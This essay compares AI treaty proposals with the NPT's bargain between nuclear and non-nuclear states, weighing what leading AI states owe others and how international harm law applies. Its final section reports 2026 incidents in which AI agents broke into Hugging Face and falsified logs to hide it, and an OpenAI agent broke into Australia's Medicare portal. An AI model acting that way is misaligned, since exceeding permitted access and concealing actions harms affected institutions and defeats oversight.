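# What AI treaty proposals modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ask of the leading AI states

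## The exchange of obligations in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Governments signed it in July 1968, it came into force in March 1970, and about 190 states now belong to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Five members, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, had nuclear weapons when they joined and kept them. In return for the other members' promise not to acquire such weapons, the five took on duties of their own, chiefly to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament.

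Several proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) take the NPT as their model. A few countries and companies hold the most capable AI systems, and a treaty might ask everyone else not to build them. This raises the question of what the holders would owe the others in return. The same question arose over nuclear weapons in 1968, when the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom promised other countries rather less than popular accounts of the treaty suggest.

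### The articles

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. States that first tested a device after that date cannot qualify. France and China qualified but did not join until 1992, so for its first two decades the treaty bound only three of the five nuclear-weapon states.

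Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state agrees not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear state agrees not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or to seek help in doing so. Selezneva (2025), *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, and a declassified American paper from the National Security Archive both describe these two articles as the core of the parties' commitments. The superpowers gave up little under Article I. Selezneva traces it to a policy of not handing over weapons, which Washington and Moscow had each followed since the start of the nuclear age. That policy had begun to weaken by about 1960, when Moscow promised China help with a bomb. Article I does not limit how many weapons a nuclear-weapon state builds for itself.

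Article III requires each non-nuclear state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under these safeguards, IAEA inspectors keep account of all fissionable material in the country's peaceful nuclear activities, so that none of it goes into weapons. Talks on the agreement had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The article imposes no safeguards on the five nuclear-weapon states.

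Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article V also offered non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excluded research costs, but it has had virtually no practical effect. Burr (2018) explains in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* that the American government regarded any nuclear explosive as equivalent to a weapon. A promise to share a benefit is worth little when the state that would have to supply it considers it too dangerous to hand over, and the same difficulty will arise with AI.

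Only Article VI addresses the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states. In it, each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The same duty covers talks on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would also cut conventional forces.

Article VI obliges every party to negotiate, so Mexico has the same duty as the United States. On the article's plain wording, a government could comply by negotiating in good faith without ever reaching an agreement, although the International Court of Justice, in a 1996 advisory opinion, read it as also requiring states to bring the talks to a conclusion. The phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, and the article sets no date for disarmament. No agency checks compliance with the duty, and the treaty as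 a whole lacks enforcement provisions, which the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes as a weakness. The other members cannot tighten the wording by outvoting the five nuclear-weapon states, because Article VIII requires all five to approve any amendment. The legal study *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* notes at the outset that the exact scope of the obligation is uncertain.

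### How the non-aligned states won Article VI

The declassified record shows where most of that uncertainty came from. According to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009), the talks took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which gave them most of its effort from July 1965 until April 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee. Eight of its members belonged to neither side's alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

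The eight non-aligned states set out their position in a joint memorandum in September 1965. Two months later the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, which lists five principles for a treaty (United Nations, *Resolutions adopted by the General Assembly during its Twentieth Session*, 1966). Two of them are that the treaty should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and that it should be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. The resolution could not bind the superpowers, but it gave the non-aligned states an agreed standard for judging later drafts.

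The superpowers' first joint draft mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, where parties declare aims but take on no duties. The documents in Shaker (2016) include an American draft of August 1965, a Soviet draft of September 1965 and the joint draft, which the two governments tabled as identical texts on 24 August 1967. American officials knew that leaving disarmament in the preamble would cause trouble. In April 1967 Henry Owen, who headed policy planning at the State Department, had written of the non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". In May Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the Americans that it would be hard to persuade non-nuclear countries to join unless the treaty gave some assurance that the nuclear powers would scale down and eventually disarm. The American arms control agency still wanted to keep disarmament in the preamble,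 because it thought an operative article would raise the question of verification and prove impossible to negotiate.

On 19 September 1967 Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, told the committee that the draft lacked the balance of obligations the General Assembly had called for. He proposed new articles, including one on disarmament. At the same meeting the American delegate explained his government's plans for an anti-missile system. Non-aligned delegates concluded that the nuclear powers intended to keep arming while the treaty restricted everyone else.

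Over the next six months the two co-chairmen rewrote the Mexican article, then accepted Swedish changes to their own version. The telegrams in Burr's collection record a reason for nearly every change.

| | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Article VI as signed | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Each nuclear-weapon state | Each party | A Soviet delegate cited the Swedish view that all signatories should have the same duty |
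| Pace | "With all speed and perseverance" | "At an early date", for the arms race | The Americans feared that review conferences could accuse the nuclear powers of failure |
| Measures | A test ban, an end to production, liquidation of stockpiles, removal of weapons from arsenals | None named | The Americans thought that they and the Soviets could never agree on a list |
| Verification | Only for general disarmament | "Effective measures", with control again only for general disarmament | Washington wanted a reference to it, Moscow refused, and the vaguer phrase satisfied both |

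The word "nuclear" was nearly left out as well. The United States would not endorse nuclear disarmament ahead of general disarmament, since the West relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces, and the co-chairmen's version of January 1968 did not specify nuclear disarmament. In February the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that the obligations on the nuclear powers had become considerably weaker, and asked for the words "nuclear" and "at an early date" to be added. The State Department agreed, telling its delegation that its main purpose was "to line up non-aligned support". Moscow accepted the additions in March, along with regular review conferences, which it had earlier resisted. Its chief negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, had been relaxed about a disarmament article from the start, saying that the two sides would be negotiating in Geneva for many years anyway,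 so recognising this in the treaty could do no harm.

Mexico also wanted the nuclear powers to have a "duty" to promote peaceful nuclear technology in other countries. Both superpowers rejected that word, and Article IV instead adopted Nigeria's milder suggestion that parties should "facilitate" exchange.

This satisfied many governments, but not all. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, saw the treaty as a "consolidation of the status quo between the nuclear haves and have nots". When the General Assembly commended the text in June 1968, four states voted against it and twenty-one abstained, according to the roll-call printed by the IAEA. The abstainers included Brazil, Burma and India, three of the eight states that had pressed for balance in 1965. The resolution called on the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament negotiations urgently, but the treaty does not include the word "urgently".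 Even some American allies were unhappy. State Department intelligence in the National Security Archive collection judged that Italy's government resented the "second-class status" the treaty gave it.

In April 1968, at a symposium of the Pugwash Conference, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, several participants suggested that non-nuclear states withhold their signatures, or at least their ratifications, until the nuclear powers had taken one or two real steps toward disarmament. An Indian participant wanted a right to leave the treaty after seven years if progress was too slow. Yet more than 90 countries had signed by the end of 1968. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015) explains that states expected the treaty to make them safer, and so would not make their own restraint depend on particular disarmament measures. That left the nuclear powers with little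 reason to promise anything precise. In March 1968 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, listed for President Johnson the proposals that his government could point to under the new article. Two of them, a complete test ban and an end to the production of bomb material, were making no progress. A third, to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, could at least "take some pressure off" the test ban issue.

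### Bargain or non-proliferation treaty

Lawyers, diplomats and historians have argued ever since over how important Article VI is to the treaty. One side sees the treaty as a bargain with three parts, often called pillars, and holds that if non-proliferation, peaceful use or disarmament fails, the other two lose their justification. Chatham House's *Why a stalling NPT is a wake-up call for global security* (2023) takes this view, describing a bargain in which the non-nuclear states forgo the bomb and the nuclear states make gradual progress towards disarmament. Many non-aligned governments go further and regard Article VI as a specific obligation to disarm that the five nuclear-weapon states have failed to meet. Harries, in a 2015 talk summarised by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, counted the three-part bargain as one of two main schools of thought about the article.

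The rival view is that the NPT is mainly a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Article VI is secondary. The George W. Bush administration interpreted the article restrictively, and Burr cites Christopher Ford's 2007 essay "Debating Disarmament" for the reasoning. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a lecture on the treaty, makes a related argument by tracing the text to two concerns among its negotiators. Some feared the spread of nuclear weapons most. Others believed that any state could deter another with a small arsenal, and feared the superpowers' arms race more. The second group's views led to Articles IV, V and VI and the right to withdraw in Article X. The lecture concludes that a reader must choose between the two concerns to make sense of the text.

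A good deal of evidence favours the narrower reading. The duties in Articles I to III are more definite than those in Article VI, which are left open, and no clause makes one set conditional on the other. British state papers from the negotiation show that officials focused on safeguards and nuclear sharing in NATO and paid little attention to Articles IV and VI. The restraint that followed may also owe little to the exchange. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* likens the early treaty to a picket fence, more signal than barrier, and attributes much of the restraint to American and Soviet pressure on allies, security guarantees and later export controls.

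But the telegrams from Geneva suggest that Article VI was part of a real exchange, even if one side gave much more than the other. Washington and Moscow accepted the article because they thought they needed the votes, although it was not the Americans' first preference. Harries, whom Burr quotes, says its political contribution was to make clear that the inequality between the two classes of state "was intended to be temporary". On this evidence, the bargain had political force but was weak in law. It is much easier for non-nuclear states to complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not delivered than to show a breach. They have complained at one review conference after another, most recently in 2026, when Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* found the five split among themselves.

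### Who would take the place of the five

In an AI treaty, the privileged class would be the leading states, those that host the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These are currently the United States and China. All others are non-frontier states, however strong their AI industries. Britain, France and Russia would therefore be in this second group, although they are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. A reciprocal obligation is a duty that the leading states, or the companies within them, accept in return for the others' restraint.

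The NPT binds governments, and the governments it left with nuclear weapons controlled their own arsenals. The most obvious difference today is that frontier AI comes mainly from frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A president can sign a promise not to transfer the technology, but firms that sell access to customers abroad would have to keep it. Every duty would need a domestic law to enforce it, and legislators and company lawyers would influence that law before it took effect.

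Copying is a harder problem. Safeguards work because inspectors can weigh, seal and count uranium and plutonium. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who obtains it can copy it without removing the original, so a check of the store would find nothing missing. An equivalent of Article I would have to prevent theft and deliberate publication as well as transfers between governments, and a mistake would be close to irreversible. Much thinking about AI inspection starts with the specialised chips that train and run the models, because they are physical and can be counted.

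The NPT's negotiators could separate, with some difficulty, the nuclear weapons that states would give up from the nuclear power industry that they would keep. Even so, West Germany, Italy and Japan worried that the treaty might hold back their civil nuclear industries. Civilian and military uses are far harder to separate in AI, since the same model can write commercial software and help an intruder break into a network. A state that agreed not to build frontier AI would give up a share of a large and growing market along with a possible weapon. It could reasonably ask for more in return than India or Mexico did in the 1960s, and the leading states would have more to lose by granting it.

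The AI frontier also keeps moving. Developers release stronger models every few months, sometimes every few weeks, and a capability that only one company has this year may be cheap and widely available the next. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes have stayed fixed because they depend on whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and AI has no comparable event. A treaty that defined its leading states by a cutoff date would soon be inaccurate, and would give the rest the permanent second-class status that Owen's memorandum warned about. A treaty that defined them by capability would need someone to keep measuring, and to tell a government when it had crossed the threshold.

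## What published AI treaty proposals ask of the leading states

Proposals for international AI agreements differ on whether and how to define a privileged class of states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) gives every party the same duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names the United States and China and puts them in charge. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a plan for governments but no treaty text. It refers to superpowers without listing them, and to "rogue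 actors" who must not get the technology.

The obligations of the leading states depend largely on the position each proposal gives them. *Superintelligence Strategy* would have them keep frontier AI and deny it to some others. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft would hold them to the same limits as every other party. Some proposals, such as the 2023 Multinational AGI Consortium, would have them pool development in a joint project. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks.) Robert Trager and colleagues suggested, also in 2023, that an international body should certify states. Chips for Peace would have the leading states share access to AI with states that accept safety rules. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would halt dangerous training only once tests showed that humans might soon lose control.

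### Superpowers that deter each other

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when their paper appeared. They argue that a state that built superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them. In their view, every other great power therefore has reason to stop such a project before it finishes. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried rival would begin with espionage, then covertly sabotage a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Missile strikes are among the most extreme steps. They think this standoff already exists and can hold without long treaty negotiations.

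Most of the plan's duties are ones the great powers would owe each other. Each should state what would provoke an attack and build its large data centres far from cities. Each should also agree not to bury or harden them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept the superpowers vulnerable to each other's missiles. Inspections would help rivals avoid sabotaging data centres that only run consumer services. AI systems might carry out the inspections, reading code on site and reporting only whether the facility is building a dangerous new model.

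The proposal involves the rest of the world mainly through controls on supply. The rogue actors are terrorist groups and "small pariah states", a far smaller set than the non-nuclear states of the NPT. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and buyers would have to report resales. Governments might also agree to ban the open release of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

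Sweden gave up the right to build nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT, but these controls would not stop it from building frontier AI. They would still send inspectors to countries that have no frontier AI. The paper gives the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally passes them on to China. To catch such cases, enforcement officers would visit buyers in person and check their chips against the declared stock.

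If a leading state breaks its side of the arrangement, the remedy is sabotage by another state. This protects China and the United States from each other as long as each can detect and reach the other's data centres. A country without a strong cyber force or long-range missiles could not carry out the sabotage itself, although it would benefit if the standoff delayed a reckless project.

The same paper dismisses a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that armed forces want precisely the capabilities it would forbid, and that a treaty without means of verification would be "toothless". Miotti's treaty is open to the second criticism, but the MIRI draft is much less so, since most of its articles concern verification.

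### The compute-cap treaty

The main provision of the treaty Miotti wrote at Conjecture, an AI company in London, is a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train one AI system. The cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and applies to armed forces as well as companies. Article II forbids parties to possess or use systems above the cap, so the leading states would have to switch off models they already have. The NPT, by contrast, let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. For models below the cap but above a lower danger threshold, each government must make developers show that they follow safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright.

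These duties come with few means of verification or enforcement. Governments report their own large concentrations of advanced chips. They commit to negotiating over access for independent investigators and over an agency to verify compliance, but with no deadline for either, whereas the NPT set deadlines for its safeguards agreements. A party that suspects someone of building forbidden AI must tell the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and may leave on six months' notice.

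The treaty also takes effect after only two ratifications. Two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force between themselves, but it would not restrain anyone near the frontier of AI development until the leading states joined.

### The copy of Article VI

Miotti acknowledges the NPT as one of his models, and its influence is clearest in Article IX of his proposed treaty. In that article, each party promises to "pursue in good faith negotiations on effective measures" to end an AI arms race and prevent any future one. The quoted words come from the opening of the NPT's Article VI, with a change in word order.

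The clause is no stricter than its model, Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in one respect it is looser. Both apply equally to every party, but the clause leaves out "at an early date", the phrase that Alva Myrdal obtained in 1968. It also omits disarmament, although the proposed treaty's ban on possessing large AI models partly serves that purpose. The proposed treaty defines nine terms in its first article but never defines an AI arms race, so a government accused of racing could reply that it was only supporting its industry.

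The clause might have more effect than its wording suggests. The parties would meet at least once a year, so they could raise complaints more often than NPT members, who hold review conferences every five years. A lawyer could also argue that the International Court of Justice's stricter reading of Article VI applies to the same words in this treaty. But the treaty gives no party the right to take another to court, because it lets the governments in a dispute choose how to settle it.

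The cap covers most of what an AI arms race would involve. Article IX matters for what the cap leaves out, such as stockpiles of chips or military uses of smaller models, but it requires only talks on these. Miotti's proposal similarly requires parties to negotiate or collaborate in good faith on outside investigators, the verification agency, and measures to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. Non-frontier states would probably care most about the benefits, but they would get the same kind of good-faith commitment that has disappointed the NPT's non-nuclear members since 1970.

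### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, also applies the same rules to every party. It would ban new training above Miotti's ceiling, as well as research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Each party would have 120 days to bring every cluster of AI chips above a set size into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor its use continuously. The threshold is the computing power of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

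Under the agreement, parties would normally refuse to sell chips to non-parties. If any state, member or not, appeared to be building superintelligence, a party could resort to sabotage, seizure or military strikes. These "protective actions" are a last resort in the draft, and sanctions should come first except in emergencies.

The limits apply equally to all parties, but the United States and China have more control over the agreement. An Executive Council, which at first consists of only these two countries, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body that runs the agreement. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries can amend the agreement for everyone, while other parties can only make recommendations. A medium-sized training run in any member country needs written approval from American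 and Chinese inspectors at the facility, so an objection from either country could stop a French laboratory's project.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement would work without both countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They would let the council grow, depending on what other powers can negotiate. Their commentary likens it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and none of them has a veto. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not sit on the council or sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and admit inspectors, much as it already accepts IAEA safeguards on its nuclear plants through an arrangement with the United States.

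In return for this control, the two leading states contribute to the coalition's regular budget, which comes from council members. They also obey the limits, which the paper acknowledges would end the United States' technological lead. Each state runs its own verification effort, opens itself to the other's, and receives everything the technical body learns.

The duties of the United States and China to the other parties are harder to enforce. Any party may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the council must approve the visit by consensus. No clause requires a council member to abstain when the site is on its own territory. The consensus rule also appears to let either country block a finding that it has broken the agreement. The main check on each would be the other's intelligence gathering. Another party could still take protective action without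 waiting for the council, but few governments would dare to attack a data centre in the United States.

Ordinary members may own and run AI chips and buy them from one another with a presumption of approval, but any sale of chip-making equipment needs the consent of both council members. The commentary presents the ability to hold chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. This amounts to a promise not to cut members off or attack them for having chips, but nobody promises to supply anything. The preamble and the review clause are modelled on the NPT, but the draft has no counterpart to Article IV, on sharing technology, or to Article VI.

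*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the MIRI draft, sets nearly the same limits on training and chips. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to superintelligence. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region. Every party has one vote in a yearly conference that decides policy and the budget. A simple majority of the council can approve a challenge inspection, so other states could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over the host government's objection. All parties share the cost, on a scale derived from UN dues. In the MIRI draft, the other states neither vote nor pay. The technical articles differ so little that the MIRI draft's two-member council is probably a political choice, based on a judgement about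 what Washington and Beijing would sign.

### Common and rare duties

The table compares the four texts by duty. For *Superintelligence Strategy*, it covers the deterrence plan and the controls on chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| Proposal | Standards | Limits | Inspection | Pooling | Access | Money | Votes | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Security for chips and model weights | No cap; threat of sabotage | Between rivals; visits to chip buyers | None | Chips for licensed buyers | None | None | None |
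| Miotti | Safeguards and audits below the cap | Same cap for all | Self-reporting; outside checks still to negotiate | Research by a future agency | Good-faith work on sharing benefits | None | No voting rules | At least yearly |
| Scher and colleagues | Only approved methods in medium-sized runs | Same cap for all, plus research ban | Continuous; challenge inspections if both leaders agree | None | Chip sales among parties | Leaders fund the agency | Leaders only | Every three years |
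| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Advance reports on medium-sized runs | Same cap for all, plus research ban | Continuous; challenge inspections by majority | None | Chip sales among parties | All parties fund the agency | One per party, plus elected council | Yearly conference |

All four texts include inspection, and a common limit and a regular conference appear in three. All four also address access, but only by permitting states to buy chips or by promising to work on sharing. The only payment they require is toward the cost of the inspecting body, and none obliges a leading state to share what its developers earn from AI. Only the book's draft would let other states outvote a leading state.

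None of the proposals requires the leading states to build frontier AI jointly. Miotti's agency would study powerful AI, but governments would first have to agree to create it. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical staged path to their agreement in which states pool resources, so that countries can benefit from AI without a full programme of their own, but they leave pooling out of the agreement's articles. They also mention a globally monitored development project as a possible condition for lifting the ban.

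The common duties are mostly those that the United States and China would want from each other, while the rare ones would benefit other countries. This is probably because the texts were written to prevent a catastrophe, and none comes from a government, let alone one that has been asked to abstain. Four texts are a small sample, and including the Multinational AGI Consortium and Chips for Peace would add entries to the columns for pooling and access.

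### Whether an equal ban needs anything in return

A defender of equal limits could argue that reciprocal obligations exist to compensate for inequality. The non-nuclear states obtained Articles IV and VI because five countries were keeping the bomb. If the United States and China also stop, they give up more than anyone else and owe nothing further. This argument is stronger if, as MIRI believes, superintelligence would kill everyone, because every state then gains from the ban whatever else it receives. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risk, which matches Harries's account of why states joined the NPT.

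The argument works for a government that shares MIRI's fear. A government that thinks the danger is remote will compare what it gives up with what others keep, and under the MIRI draft the leading states keep a lot. The cap applies only to new training and heavy retraining of older models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and they could keep running them. Some of these models are public, and Article XIII lets owners control access to the rest, even when the technical body has tested them. Developers would also keep adding stronger models for as long as negotiations lasted. The effect would resemble the NPT's cutoff of January 1967, although a state that joined later would at least face the same ban on new models as everyone else.

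Owners keep their existing chips under monitoring, and the council may limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth. This limit could keep each country's share of the world's computing power close to what it was when the treaty was signed. The United States and China would decide on exceptions, and because they control amendments, they would also decide when the ban ended.

Miotti's treaty avoids much of this. It bans possession of the largest models and leaves the decision to lift the cap to an international agency. Leading states that complied could fairly claim to owe the others little beyond proof of compliance, which the treaty as written does not guarantee. That claim is weaker under the MIRI draft, because states that could no longer build such models could reasonably ask to use the ones that remain and to have a say in when the restrictions end.

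## Why states without frontier AI claim a right to make demands

A non-frontier state that wants access to frontier AI, or a say over it, has to explain why the United States or China should agree. One argument is that AI built in a leading state can do harm elsewhere, so its government owes other countries some care regardless of which treaties they have signed. This gives a state a legal claim, but a narrow one. Another argument, modelled on the NPT, is that a state that gives up a technology for everyone's safety should get something back. This can support wider demands, such as access or money, but mainly from states whose restraint matters to the leading states.

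### The duty not to harm other states

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

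In 1949 the International Court of Justice set out a related rule, that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Mines in Albania's part of the Corfu Channel had wrecked one British destroyer and damaged another. The judges did not establish who had laid the mines, but they held that Albania must have known of them and should have warned the ships.

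In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, set out the rule on harm in a series of articles. The articles require a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the risks, and notify and consult the countries that might be harmed. They define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, adopted much the same definition in a resolution on the environment beyond national jurisdiction. Including unlikely disasters makes the definition suit AI, since most experts who warn of a catastrophe do not call it likely, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*.

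The 2001 articles are not a treaty, but their central duty is also customary law, which binds even states that have signed no treaty. The Institut de Droit International (2023) supports this by citing the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which also interpreted Article VI of the NPT.

A Columbia Law School blog on climate law explains that the test for this duty is due diligence, meaning the care a state took. A government that took every reasonable precaution has met the duty even if harm follows. According to *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023), the care required depends on factors including what the state knew, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and how likely and severe the harm would be. For frontier AI, these factors call for a good deal of care from the United States and China, which have capable officials and can regulate the developers directly.

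The court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change described the care that states owe the climate as "stringent", according to a University of Auckland commentary. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that the court also found that a government fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of a risk, and that the duty covers harm that builds up from the acts of many states and the private actors under their jurisdiction. Both findings would help a state worried about AI.

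All of this law developed around smoke, water and carbon dioxide. The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". That almost certainly excludes the copying of a database, and it is arguable whether it includes a power cut caused by software. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the damage could be irreversible. They treat it as a general principle of international law, combine it with the human right to life, and conclude that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. But they concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so the argument helps a foreign government less than it helps a state's own citizens.

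Rules on state conduct online fit AI agents better. Government experts at the UN agreed in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps to end harmful cyber activity on its territory. Estonia, Finland and France, among others, regard this duty of due diligence as binding law, but Britain has said that state practice does not yet support a binding rule.

### How much risk one state would accept for everyone

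A state that hosts frontier AI has a reason to take too little care, because much of the possible damage would fall on people it does not answer to. Suppose a project would bring its host a benefit B and carries a probability p of a worldwide harm H. If the host counted everyone's losses, it would go ahead only when p was below B/H. If it bears a share s of the harm and counts only its own losses, it would go ahead whenever p was below B/(sH), a limit 1/s times as high. With s = 0.04, the host would accept a probability of harm 25 times as high.

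Suppose a project is worth $500 billion to its host state and could cause $100 trillion in harm, a little less than a year of world output. A decision-maker who counted every loss would accept up to a 0.5% chance of that harm. The host would bear only $4 trillion of the loss, so if it counted only its own losses, it would accept up to a 12.5% chance.

The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a share of 0.04 fits a harm that kills people everywhere at the same rate. China's share of such a harm would be about 0.17, making the total about six times the harm to China. If the harm were purely economic, the American share would be about a quarter, and the total would be only about four times the harm to the United States.

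The leading states can reasonably reply that AI's benefits cross borders too. A drug designed with AI in Boston can treat patients in Nairobi. If the host receives a share b of the world's benefit, the factor becomes b/s. A host that kept half the benefit would still tolerate 12.5 times too much risk. At 4%, its interests would match the world's, and below that it would be too cautious. It is hard to estimate b. Foreign customers pay for most of what they receive, so only the value above the price counts as a benefit to them, while profits, taxes and military advantages stay mostly at home.

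The calculation also assumes that governments weigh losses in proportion to their size. Few would accept a 12.5% chance of their own population's death for any sum, so a dispute over a harm that large is more likely to be about p. In a race, however, a government that expects its rival to build the system anyway may give even its own losses less weight because it sees them as unavoidable.

### What Australia could claim after the Medicare breach

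In 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission, which gave governments small but real cases to argue over. VOA, the American state broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so the break-in itself gave foreign governments little basis for a claim.

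The breach of the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, crossed a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into the Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time. It found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, and it read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

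OpenAI discovered the intrusion around 11 August while reviewing past agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* counted 84 days between the breach and the email.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and spoke of legal consequences, but Australian law offered few. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the intent or knowledge, even though it may not have foreseen the agent's actions. The federal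 police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

A claim against the United States would be harder still. International law does not normally treat a private company's acts as the state's own, so Australia would have to show that Washington had failed to exercise due diligence. Under the Corfu Channel rule, it would need evidence that American officials knew of the intrusion, and OpenAI itself did not learn of it until almost two months later. Australia could argue instead that the United States should have had rules to prevent or report such intrusions. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, gave this some support when he told VOA that Washington and Beijing would need domestic systems for reporting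 serious incidents before the incident channel they agreed in September could work. But a claim for harm also requires the harm to be significant, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had called the hack "relatively minor".

Australia's stronger complaint is about the delay. Albania was held at fault in 1949 for failing to warn, and under the 2001 articles a state must notify others of an emergency without delay. OpenAI took about thirty days to give notice after finding the breach. But those duties bind governments, not companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that telling a victim was at their discretion. They added that they would welcome a law on it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

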